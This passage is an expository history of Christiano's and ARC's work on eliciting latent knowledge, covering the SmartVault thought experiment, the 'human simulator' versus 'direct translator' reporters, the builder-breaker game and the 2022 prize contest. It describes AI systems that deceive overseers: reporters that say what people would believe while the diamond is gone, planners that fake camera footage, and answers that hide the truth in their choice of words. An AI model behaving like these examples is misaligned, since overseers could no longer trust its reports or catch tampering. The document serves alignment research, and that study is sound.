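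Suppose every husky in the training photographs is standing on snow, but the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network may learn that a dog is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is white. This hypothesis fits the training photographs perfectly, but so does the hypothesis that huskies are large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Even people who have never seen a husky find the first hypothesis absurd and much prefer the second.

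If the training set is small, the problem is easy to solve. A person studies the set, draws the right lessons, and labels a random sample of the new photographs. A network then learns to imitate these labels and labels the rest. The network never has to generalise from snow to grass, because the person has already done so.

With millions of photographs, no person could absorb the training set. Christiano's method instead searches for a text z that states the lessons of the data. People judge how plausible z is, and how likely each training label would be if z were true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement so that the search can use them millions of times. The search then looks for the z that maximises

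log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where both probabilities are human judgements and the sum covers every training photograph x with its label y. The snow rule and the wolf rule get the same score from the sum. If people consider the wolf rule a thousand times more plausible, it wins by log 1,000, or about 6.9. People who have read the winning z then label a sample of the new photographs, and a network imitates them.

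The method works only if people can judge and use z. A description such as "large, fluffy and wolf-like" is short, but everything a good network has learned about how dogs look would fill a very long book, and much of it might be impossible to put into words. Amplification could help people consult a z too long to read, but the method would then depend on the same unproven assumption of universality. The method might also require far more resources than ordinary training. The newsletter added that techniques for preventing harmful goals from arising in training might deal with unsafe priors anyway, which would make the method unnecessary.

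Christiano still thought it was part of the solution. One could let a network learn the world model and use the human prior only to choose a translation between that model and human concepts. But in 2021 he set this aside and asked whether ordinary training could produce a network that does the translating itself.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

The simplest version of that idea is to train a model to answer questions and hope that it answers honestly. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes a model that predicts the announcement of a merger because it has inferred that the executives have been talking for a month. If asked, the model should mention those talks. The hope is that there is a simple way to translate its world model into language, and that gradient descent will find it.

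In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to teach models to answer questions honestly. In his setup, a model watches video of recent events and answers questions about what happens next, and people supply the training answers. The main reason this could fail is that training might produce an instrumental model instead of the intended one. The intended model translates its world model into language. The instrumental model has a similar world model but uses it to predict what the people who write the training answers would say. If someone is going to blackmail Alice and hide it well, only the intended model reports the blackmail.

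He saw two reasons to expect training to produce the instrumental model. First, people sometimes answer wrongly, and only the instrumental model fits their wrong answers. Second, the instrumental model may be simpler. A good world model already contains people, so predicting their answers adds little complexity, while a translation has to specify what many words mean.

Christiano illustrated the second reason with made-up numbers. He measured simplicity in bits, where a model that takes b bits to specify has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵇ. In his example, the world model takes about a trillion bits, the intended translation adds 10,000, and the instrumental prediction adds only 1,000. The instrumental model is therefore 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable before training begins.

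His remedy was to make the translation useful for something else. The network has one world model and two heads, which are separate final parts that each produce an answer. The specification proceeds in two stages:

- The first stage fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. This costs N/2 + 11,000 bits.
- The second stage fills in the other half, accepting only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions. Without this condition it would cost N/2 bits.

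The heads agree only if the people in the world model use words the way the translation says they do. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible kinds of people uses words that way, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is (N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model. The bits needed to specify what words mean are offset because those meanings also help predict how people talk.

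### Breaking the tie

A tie isn't enough, so Christiano added a more complex process for answering questions. In the simple process, one person answers them, while the complex process also uses recordings, other people and AI assistants, and catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The two heads have to agree only on questions that the simple process gets right. The first head, whose answers the developers will use, also has to fit a larger set of questions, including those where the complex process has caught a mistake. Predicting the complex process takes 2,000 bits in his example.

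| First head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total beyond N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Predicts the simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Intended | Predicts the complex process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the simple process | at least 2,000 | under 1,000 | over 1,000 |

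An honest first head wins on these figures, but the last row depends on Christiano's assumption that agreement between the complex process and the simple one saves few bits. He supposed that their agreement is unsurprising because the complex process will usually accept the simple one's answers. If agreement saved 2,000 bits, prediction could win again. He called the whole set of assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

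The training answers also have to be good enough that training never penalises the honest head. Suppose a person overlooks a chair partly hidden in the video. This does no harm if the model missed it too, but if the model detected the chair, training penalises it for counting correctly. Christiano wanted to avoid errors that the model could recognise. He suggested comparing pairs of the model's answers, recording a preference only when people are confident in it, and having the model help explain people's mistakes. But to know which errors a model can recognise, the overseer needs to know much of what the model knows, which is the problem of informed oversight again.

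The two heads could also agree too easily. The second stage might make the instrumental head a copy of the intended one, so Christiano expected to recover at most the bits already used for the translation. Training might also favour a very simple world in which all questions have simple answers. He could block this by holding the intended head fixed when adjusting for agreement, but that made the algorithm harder to analyse, and he felt very uneasy about it. A reader was puzzled that Christiano counted bits as though training picked from a list of models, when gradient descent moves through a continuous space.

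Another reader doubted that the two models differ, since people decide what counts as the real answer. Christiano replied that a model might say "No one entered the datacenter" when it means that someone entered and erased every trace from the surveillance logs. The reader then pointed out that "no one" could reasonably mean "no unauthorised person", but that ambiguity doesn't make the answer about the intruder acceptable.

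Christiano thought it unlikely that many of the proposal's details would survive. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which came out of joint work with him on the idea, identifies many problems and patches some of them.

### Two world models and a map between them

The instrumental model adds little to the network, partly because the network needs a model of people anyway. In his next post on the subject, Christiano looked for a case in which the same error would arise without that advantage, and found one in the difference between a person's world model and an AI's.

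The person's world model has a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability P for each, and a function O that gives the video each history would produce. The AI's model has its own set S′, with P′ and O′. Both models produce the same kind of video, but the AI's might represent a room as small movable parts, while the person's represents it as whole objects. A map c from S′ to S translates the AI's histories into the person's. The intended way to answer a question is to infer from the video what happened in the AI's terms, use c to translate that into the person's terms, and read off the answer.

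The other way avoids c. It takes the AI's history s′, works out the video O′(s′) it would produce, and asks what a person would conclude from that video:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

Suppose that in one of the AI's histories a cat is in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The map c distinguishes these histories, but their videos are identical, so c* maps both to the same beliefs. A person who considers hacked cameras rare will conclude in both cases that there is a cat.

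Here the overseer's problem has become how to translate between two ontologies. Like de Blanc's φ, the map c goes from the unfamiliar model to the familiar one. Christiano called this a traditional problem in the AI alignment community and mentioned ontological crises, ontology identification and the related idea of model splintering.

That credit concerned a part of the problem Christiano had decided not to work on. A person's model may have no place for some of what the AI knows. If the AI models bacteria and the person doesn't, c discards the bacteria, and Alice's cough looks like chance. A plan might depend on tiny machines that c removes from the description, so that people seem to be in control when they aren't. Christiano had expected this problem to be severe, but he changed his mind because events that people can't understand matter to them only through consequences they can understand.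 If the machines slightly bias people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips, the AI can report the bias in terms they understand, even if it can't explain the machines.

That left the corrupted video, which he considered a different aspect of ontology identification from the one people usually discussed. It seems close to the concern in MIRI's sandwich example, where a system could fake what it observes. His optimism about the first part was tentative and depended on people being otherwise competitive with their AI.

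### Why the honest map is hard to favour

The two-headed method doesn't obviously help here. An honest model has to specify c, while a dishonest one has to specify the person's world model instead, and can save bits because that model must agree with the AI's about ordinary videos. People learned their world model largely by looking for a simple one that predicts well, so it should take few bits to specify. There is no similar reason to expect c to be simple. Christiano thought this comparison was shaky but still considered the problem real.

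He sketched several ways out. One uses changes that people can describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let f′ be the effect of a change t in the AI's model and f its effect in the person's. A correct translation should satisfy

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)),

so that making the change and then translating gives the same result as translating first. Suppose a screen covers only the camera's current view. In the AI's model, turning the camera reveals the edge of the screen. Under c*, the person starts from a real cat and expects to see the same room from another angle, so the two sides disagree and the condition rejects c*.

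De Blanc had required something very similar of his maps in 2011, though Christiano didn't attribute the idea to him. The approach also needs f′, and nobody has written down what "turn the camera" means for the AI's internal numbers. If f′ has to be learned too, training can produce one that relies on c*. This f′ would move the faked room to another state that looks like an ordinary room from the new angle, so the wrong map would satisfy the condition.

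Another idea was to have AI assistants place better sensors until predicting what people would conclude became more complicated than translating. But people would need to trust the assistants' account of what the new sensors measure, and a model might find a simple summary of even an elaborate investigation. Christiano also found it odd to build physical sensors to learn something the model already represents.

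Christiano also considered changing how training scores the answers. Someone who sees only the video can't be sure whether the cat is real or the camera was hacked, but the AI may know. A score that penalises uncertainty would then favour the honest map. But a third kind of model reports whatever it expects to score highest when people judge it later. No model can score higher than this one, and he thought it was about as simple as c*.

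*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a week's work with Christiano on the corrupted-video problem. Its author called it incomplete and later marked it obsolete because ARC's December report had replaced it. In that report, Christiano and colleagues called the honest model the "direct translator" and the alternative the "human simulator".

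## Eliciting latent knowledge as posed in December 2021

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had compared an honest question-answering model with one that predicts what people would say. The December document turned this comparison into a problem that other researchers could work on. Christiano and colleagues specified a system, a way to train it and the wrong answer they feared, and explained why each training method they had considered could still produce that answer.

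### Predictor, planner and reporter

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault called the SmartVault. It has so many moving parts that its owner doesn't know how to use them all against a robber, so a computer system chooses the actions. The central part of the system is the predictor, a neural network that forecasts what a camera would show after a given sequence of actions. A planner searches over many sequences and runs each one through the predictor. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system carries out the sequence with the best predicted judgement.

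The planner returns the sequence whose footage looks best, and footage of a convincing fake looks as good as footage of the diamond. The planner can therefore return a sequence that produces a fake even if no part of the system intends to deceive. A stronger planner is more likely to find such a sequence, because it searches more plans that no person could understand.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to keep the powerful search and find a way to question the predictor. They pictured the predictor's work as two steps, predicting what will happen and then producing the footage. The reporter, a second head on the same network, uses the results of the first step to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If people could trust its answers, they could reject a plan that led to a theft even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

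The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask only questions people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways anyone would notice. People label these cases, and the developers hope the reporter will also answer honestly in harder ones.

### Two reporters with the same training score

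The direct translator answers from what the predictor represents about the vault. The human simulator answers what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions. Here is how they would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four illustrative cases:

| What happens | Predicted footage | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door locks before a robber arrives | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
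| A robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a perfect fake image | Diamond on its pedestal | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

The training data contain cases like the first three, where both reporters match every label, so gradient descent could produce either one. The reporters disagree in the last case, which arises only once a stronger planner finds plans that people can't see through. If training has produced the human simulator, the planner can again succeed by fooling the camera.

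Adding the last case to the training data with the label "yes" would make things worse, because only the human simulator would match it. Any systematic human mistake has this effect. Christiano and colleagues set the problem aside because training could go wrong even with perfect labels, and because a method that favored the direct translator would tolerate some mistakes. If such a method needed only 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

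Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* applies the example to a chatbot that gives whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. The chatbot answers yes when asked whether it is now completely honest.

### Two networks of causes

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that both the predictor and the person reason with Bayesian networks, so that it can specify exactly what each reporter does. A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probability of its values given the values of the variables pointing to it. Inference means fixing the observed values and calculating the probabilities of the other variables' values.

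The two networks may divide up the world very differently. In one of the document's examples, the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. The person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the person's values covers its location.

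The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's network and does the rest of its inference in the person's. Suppose the owner believes that on a given night the diamond stays put with probability 0.99, that someone steals it and leaves an empty pedestal with probability 0.0099, and that someone steals it and leaves a perfect image with probability 0.0001. The list of actions means nothing to the owner. Given footage that shows the diamond, the human simulator reports that it is present with probability

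0.99 / (0.99 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.9999.

The predictor may give the image a probability of 0.97 because it represents what the actions do. The direct translator then reports a probability of at most 0.03 that the diamond is present. These reporters correspond to the maps c and c* in Christiano's earlier post.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that no real neural network is one large Bayesian network. But they argued that a training method meant to work for every predictor has to work for one that is, and that a messier predictor probably wouldn't make honesty easier to train. They also couldn't say precisely what the translating functions should be in general, or why such functions should exist, but they only needed to find cases in which the right translation was clear and a method still failed.

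### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" organises the research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder says what the desired reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the world is impossible or that training would not in fact favour the bad reporter. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new method. The game ends either with a method that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or with a world that defeats every method anyone can think of.

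The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. "Eliciting latent knowledge" has no definition of "knows" and relies on signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the diamond's location and helps the model predict the footage accurately. Human judgement decides in the end. The report describes this as unsatisfying but workable, because in all the failures found by then there was little doubt that the model knew its answer was wrong.

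A solution starts from what the document calls the unaligned benchmark, the system that developers would have built without worrying about honesty. The builder may change its design and training so that it also answers questions. Training must take a similar amount of computation, and the new system must run about as fast and predict about as well as the old one. The new system must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than some other answer.

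Christiano and colleagues called this narrow elicitation, because it covers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. A model may attribute this to chance, since people have no better explanation of why anyone picks a 7. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes Bob say "Paris", it would be wrong to answer that he learned it at school, because people do have that explanation for how he knows the capital, and here it is false.

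*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggested that narrow answers might be enough for safety. Its reasoning was that if AI systems can keep people alive, healthy and free to learn, harder questions about what makes a good future can wait for wiser people to answer.

The insistence on the worst case came from a fear that methods that work for AI systems at human level would fail soon after systems passed that level, with little warning and no time to replace them. It also made research quick, because a few people can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. The drawback is that the game rejects a method that fails in a single far-fetched world, even if the method would help in most realistic ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" partly makes up for this in an appendix on what its authors would do if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train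 many reporters with different data and methods, and distrust a plan if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that has gone wrong will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only a few reporters give it.

### Better-informed labellers

The human simulator in the table fails because it reproduces the beliefs of someone who only watches the footage. One response is to let a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of tampering. If a reporter imitates the observer, its answer contradicts the label, so training penalises it.

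The breaker responds with a reporter that still reasons inside the human network, but more thoroughly. It checks all hundred weaknesses, including number 9, and matches the operator's labels. If the planner later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter will miss the attack because nothing in the human network represents that fact.

The builder can try to teach people the missing facts. AI assistants could run experiments, propose hypotheses and explain the results to the operator. Christiano and colleagues generously assumed, for the sake of argument, that debate and amplification would make these assistants honest. Even then, the assistants may be too slow. Gradient descent found the predictor's network because it predicts well, whereas the assistants have to improve the human network in steps that people understand. Training a model to explain why a protein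 folds as it does could take far more computation than training one only to predict its shape. Since a solution can't use much more computation than the original system, the assistants may be unable to teach people some of the predictor's knowledge. A reporter that reasons as well as it can within the improved human network would then match every label and still miss some attacks.

Another option is Christiano's imitative generalisation, in which people would adopt the best network that a search can find instead of building it up by their own methods. But that network may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then they could predict the footage but not tell whether the diamond is there.

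People could still make progress, because they could inspect the network itself. The document compares them to people whose universe is a simulation and who receive its source code from the aliens running it. Those people might need tens of thousands of years to discover the rules for themselves, but only a few years to recognise which parts of the code correspond to chairs and people. But nobody could say how people would recognise the right correspondence for an arbitrary network, and training a reporter to find it brings back the problem of the human simulator.

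*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the name ontology identification for the case in which the predictor does inference in some probabilistic model and the main challenge is to match that model to the human one. It describes the mismatch as unlikely to look much like the one between atoms and solid objects. The greater concern is a network full of useful patterns that don't correspond to anything people have words for. The rest of the problem includes predictors that run their own searches or train further models while making a prediction. The paper leaves open whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

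### Penalties on the reporter

Better labels left the two reporters tied, so the next group of methods looks inside the reporter. Training minimises

error on the training questions + λ · penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. When two reporters have the same error, the one with the smaller penalty wins. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

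Penalizing complexity seems promising. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, while a direct translator only has to say where each human concept appears in the predictor. For a single question about diamonds, the translator may need to locate only a few concepts. But the breaker can make the predictor as large and strange as they like, while the human model stays the same size. If the two differ enough, the translation takes more space to write down than the human model.

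Christiano and colleagues worked through an example set in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but the inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, while the human simulator has to store how each object behaves. If an object had ten million cells, its pattern could take ten million bits to record, but "moves diagonally" would still be a short description. A complexity penalty would therefore favour the human simulator.

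Computation time may be a better choice, because a human simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question, whereas a direct translator might look the answer up. But the predictor's size is a problem again, since the lookup is slow if the network has 10¹³ variables and the answer depends on a large share of them. The builder can reply that the predictor has already done the hard inference to make its predictions, so the direct translator can reuse the results, while the human simulator has to start from the footage.

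This saving only matters if the training questions require hard inference. For most scenes, a quick guess at what a person would believe may be accurate enough. Some scenes are hard, such as one that shows an encrypted message, but the predictor may be unable to decrypt it either, in which case the direct translator gains nothing. The document leaves open whether someone could design questions that the human simulator answers slowly and the direct translator answers quickly, and it describes this counterexample as more hopeful than the earlier ones.

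A related proposal penalizes the reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads, including the predictor's. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a screen that later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed whether the screen rips, because a person's answer depends on that.

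The breaker changes the robber's plan. The robber now first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is therefore finishes sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favors the reporter that the builder wanted to exclude.

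Another idea relied on a direct translator being specific to one predictor. If it tests whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, it will produce nonsense on a network that numbers its variables differently. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors, and the builder can penalise it for that. Christiano had earlier tried a similar approach, in which the length of a detailed translation would be offset by how much it reveals about the predictor. But a human simulator could store a description of the right predictor and answer nonsensically for any other. That description can be short if a few simple laws generate the whole enormous network, as they do in the Game of Life.

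### Answers that fit together

All these penalties treat each question separately. The builder can also compare the reporter's answers across many plans. In the document's example, the vault stops the robber in 1% of cases and fakes the footage in another 1%. Some plans include a step, X, that repeatedly reads the same place in the computer's memory. The predictor represents that this corrupts nearby memory and gives control of the camera, so it puts the probability of tampering at 49% when a plan includes X. People can see X but think it is irrelevant, so they still put the probability at 1%.

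For plans with X, the predictor therefore expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. In those cases, the human simulator treats a real rescue and a fake as equally likely, as a person would. Across all plans with X, it reports tampering with a probability of 25% and a safe diamond with a probability of 25%. It almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain the footage, whereas independent events with these probabilities would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a rescue in 1%, and one does not tend to exclude the other.

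People could notice this pattern without knowing what X does. They would see that X makes the diamond look safe far more often than they expected, and that the reporter's answers imply, for no apparent reason, that two events tend not to happen together. Penalizing such patterns would count against the human simulator.

A more elaborate bad reporter could start with the human simulator's answers and adjust them to remove the suspicious pattern. To do this, it must compute in which direction people misjudge the effects of X. Running the predictor many times to find out would be slow enough for a time penalty to matter, but a smaller model could reveal the same mistake. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human network, the reporter could run a model twice the size of the human network many times and still use less computation than the direct translator.

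ARC considered this argument far from conclusive. The bad reporter's task gets harder when it can't tell which other answers people will compare with the one it is giving, just as two suspects find it harder to keep a false story consistent when the police question them separately. Some such check might make honesty the easiest policy. ARC was most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, an idea it pursued in its later programme.

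ARC found a counterexample to every method in the game but was still optimistic. It had first thought the difficulty was finding any training objective that favored the direct translator, and several of its penalties did favor it in the simplest cases. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The prize contest

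The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* opened the game to anyone, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and a deadline of 15 February 2022. An entry had to survive the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need to describe a new feature of the world to defeat it, but it didn't have to solve the problem. The top prize was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

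The rules listed several features that an entry had to handle together. The predictor's network could be arbitrarily large and still have a short description. After a successful attack, perhaps no further action would reveal it, because the camera and controls would be connected only to a simulation. People might see nothing in common between undetectable tampering and the obvious tampering in the training data. According to the rules, better data alone would probably not be enough, and a penalty would probably have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

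ARC also used the contest to find and train researchers. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended it to people without much experience because each entry needed only one move and an answer to the likely counter-move. It said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out of jobs there because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

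The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave $11,000 to four people for ideas they had sent in before the contest. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it received 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000. The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

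Some proposals would reward a reporter for answers that are useful to another AI system. This seems to favour the truth, because the human simulator's false "yes" would not help a system whose task depends on where the diamond really is. The reporter could still earn the reward by giving the human simulator's answers and hiding the truth in its choice of words, just as the cat pictures in the informed oversight example could carry messages in their last digits. The other system would learn to read the code, while people would still read that the diamond is safe. To prevent this, the builder would have to make the other system understand the answers only as people do, which again requires specifying what the words mean to people.

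Other proposals tried to prevent the mismatch. In the forum discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a commenter described an idea to "force ontological compatibility" between the model and people, which ARC thought its existing counterexamples already addressed. If the most accurate network doesn't use human concepts, a constraint that makes it use them will make the predictions worse or require more resources for training, and the rules allow a solution to do only a little of either.

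No entry won $50,000 from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The 32 winning entries had at least required some new work from the breaker, or had contributed a counterexample or a clarification, but ARC still treated the problem as unsolved. It later described a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption of independence, as central to its approach.

### What the document inherited

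The diamond is the most visible link to the earlier literature. Yudkowsky had chosen it for the diamond maximizer because physics defines it precisely. The 2021 document cites Arbital's article on ontology identification, which discusses that example at length. It gives no source for its own diamond, but the example was probably borrowed directly. The diamond has a different purpose here, since the owner never needs to define it in terms of atoms. The question is only whether a familiar object is in the room.

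Christiano and colleagues credited MIRI's researchers and wrote that they meant to use "ontology identification" in "roughly the same way as prior work". ARC's announcement likewise described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. De Blanc's two ontologies belonged to one agent before and after a discovery, while those in the 2021 report belong to a machine and a person at the same time. Christiano and colleagues thought this was mostly a difference of framing. They saw a larger difference in their focus on plain cases such as a hacked camera. Earlier writers had often wanted a translation that would also work in unfamiliar situations.

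The overseer in the document comes from Christiano's own work. As in his 2016 post, people judge outputs and supply labels but lack something the model knows. However, the document mentions informed oversight only in a footnote, and its main text assumes that debate and amplification work and considers which problems remain. Christiano thought the most severe difficulties would remain even then, so the document treats the older research on oversight more as a source of tools than as an earlier statement of the same problem.

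Two proposals from 2016 resemble the reporter. Taylor and colleagues proposed that an agent output a report along with its story, and a post by Christiano suggested training a second model to extract explanations from an agent's computation. The 2021 reporter is closer to Christiano's suggestion because it reads the predictor's internal results. Christiano is also an author of the 2021 document, so the reporter probably developed from his post. The document cites the agenda by Taylor and colleagues for its discussion of environmental goals, not for reports, so the similar wording is weak evidence that the reporter came from their proposal.

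### What was new

Christiano and colleagues described their main contributions as "a more precise discussion of the problem", of possible approaches and of why it seems hard. They credited Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* with "essentially the same counterexample" as their human simulator. Yudkowsky had concentrated on errors in the labels and on the overseer's place in the system's own world model, while they focused on the chance that training would favor a simple human model even if every label was right.

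"Eliciting latent knowledge" also no longer relied on an argument from Christiano's posts earlier in the year, that the dishonest model adds little complexity because a good world model already contains people and the network can reuse that part. A reporter could build a model of human reasoning from scratch and still be simpler than one that translates out of a very large network, so preventing it from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would not solve the problem.

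The document added a bad reporter specified closely enough to test proposals against. This reporter reads the footage and the actions, does the best inference it can in the human network, and answers questions based on the result. Anyone proposing a new penalty can check whether it would penalize this reporter more than the direct translator, and in which worlds.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also applied the test to older proposals. Its authors believed that de Blanc's method fails in much the same way as their own penalties, because it would match a state with tampered sensors to the normal state it imitates, just as it matched the screen to the diamond in the vault. They added that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who had not claimed to solve the worst case. They sympathised with the proposal by Taylor and colleagues to learn a measure of similarity by which the world changes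 only slowly over time, but had not found a way to turn it into a promising method.

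## Where the three problems coincide and where they come apart

The three problems coincide in the vault example but differ in others. In the vault, the owner wants the diamond to be there, the overseer can't see that it is gone, and the model doesn't report it, so all three problems concern the same fact. This example seems to support a later reviewer of the 2021 document, who described eliciting latent knowledge as an old problem with very good new packaging.

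### Cases that separate the problems

In the plagiarism case, the overseer knows what copying is and lacks only the fact that this novel matches a forgotten book. Suppose the agent keeps its records in plain English, with an entry for each book it has drawn on. Ontology identification is not a problem here, because the records don't need translating. Informed oversight is still a problem, because the overseer sees only the novel and the agent gains nothing by showing the entry.

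A solution to the 2021 problem would help if the overseer could attach a reporter to the agent's network. If the records were in English, an honest reporter would only have to read out the right entry, while a human simulator would have to work out what a reader would believe. A penalty on complexity would probably favour the honest reporter, which suggests that much of the difficulty in 2021 came from the mismatch between ontologies and not only from the missing fact. But if another company ran the agent and kept its internals private, a reporter would have nothing to read. The overseer would have to return to the 2016 methods, such as rewarding the agent for an explanation.

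Informed oversight doesn't arise for Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, because nobody scores what it does. It starts with a utility function and more computing power than anyone has, but someone still has to find diamond in its world model. A reporter that could correctly report whether a familiar stone is in a familiar room would not be enough, because the maximizer may consider rearranging whole planets and will choose whatever scores highest. A formula that found carbon atoms in any program, given unlimited computation, would solve Yudkowsky's problem but not ARC's 2021 problem. ARC's builder can use only a little more computation than the original system, and also has to translate words such as "robber", which physics doesn't define.

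Suppose a plan for the vault relies on a physical process that no person has a concept for. If the process removes the diamond, the owner still has a concept for the result. The reporter has to answer that the diamond is gone, and the overseer can reject the plan without learning how the process works.

The process might instead leave the diamond alone and act on its owner, who gives it away five years later for reasons that feel like their own. Humans have no concept of this process, so ontology identification can't locate one. Under the 2021 problem, the reporter may attribute the change to chance. Informed oversight, as Christiano described it by early 2019, is stricter because the agent knows something bad about the plan that the overseer doesn't.

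| Case | Ontology identification | Informed oversight | Eliciting latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied novel, records in English | Doesn't arise | Arises | Arises, but is probably easy with access to the records |
| Diamond maximizer | Arises | Doesn't arise | A solution would cover only familiar situations |
| Unknown process takes the diamond | Arises for "diamond" | Arises | Arises, and "it is gone" is a sufficient answer |
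| Unknown process changes the owner | Has no concept to find | Arises | Accepts "chance" as an answer |

Eliciting latent knowledge therefore differs from both older problems. It concentrates on cases where a person can't check an answer and the model that could supply it doesn't use the person's concepts. It doesn't require a goal that holds in every possible world, or an overseer who learns everything the agent knows about a plan.

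### Whether one solution would contain the other

There is still an argument that a full solution to the 2021 problem would solve ontology identification on the way:

1. The solution works for every predictor that gradient descent could produce, whatever ontology the predictor uses.
2. Its reporter answers any question in human terms correctly whenever the predictor knows the answer.
3. To say correctly how much diamond a predicted state contains, the reporter must in effect map that state to the human concept of diamond.
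4. A planner can use the reporter's answers as a utility function, with U(s) equal to the amount of diamond reported for state s.

If all four premises hold, the solution finds diamond in any such world model and lets an agent pursue it.

The second premise requires more than ARC did, and the fourth premise depends on the second. Suppose a planner compares a million plans and picks the one for which the reporter gives the highest weight of diamond. For all but ten plans, the reporter gives the correct weight, which is never above 500 carats. The other ten lead to states so strange that people couldn't agree on what counts as diamond, so nothing in training determines the reporter's answer. If it happens to report 10,000 carats for one of them, the planner will choose that plan. So a reporter that is right in every clear case can protect a diamond in a vault but still be a poor goal for a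 maximizer.

Another objection is that the map would be hidden in the reporter's weights, so people could use it without learning what makes it correct. Christiano and colleagues suggested what a theory of its correctness might look like. The predictor and the person both predict well because their models each correspond in some way to reality. An honest reporter would combine the two correspondences, going from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the person's concepts. They thought a better understanding of this relationship might help, but they weren't sure a solution needed it.

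An agent might also change its ontology after the reporter is finished. This seems less serious, since a general method for training reporters could produce a new reporter if the agent waits and people are still available to label examples.

Solving ontology identification would not necessarily solve eliciting latent knowledge, because it is only part of the problem posed in 2021. Christiano and colleagues distrusted research that assumes one part is solved to work on the rest, since the hardest cases could fall between the parts.

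### Narrow and ambitious elicitation

ARC asked only for narrow elicitation, which is limited to familiar questions with clear answers. A more ambitious version would settle borderline cases, explain new concepts, or tell people when something they would object to had influenced their decisions.

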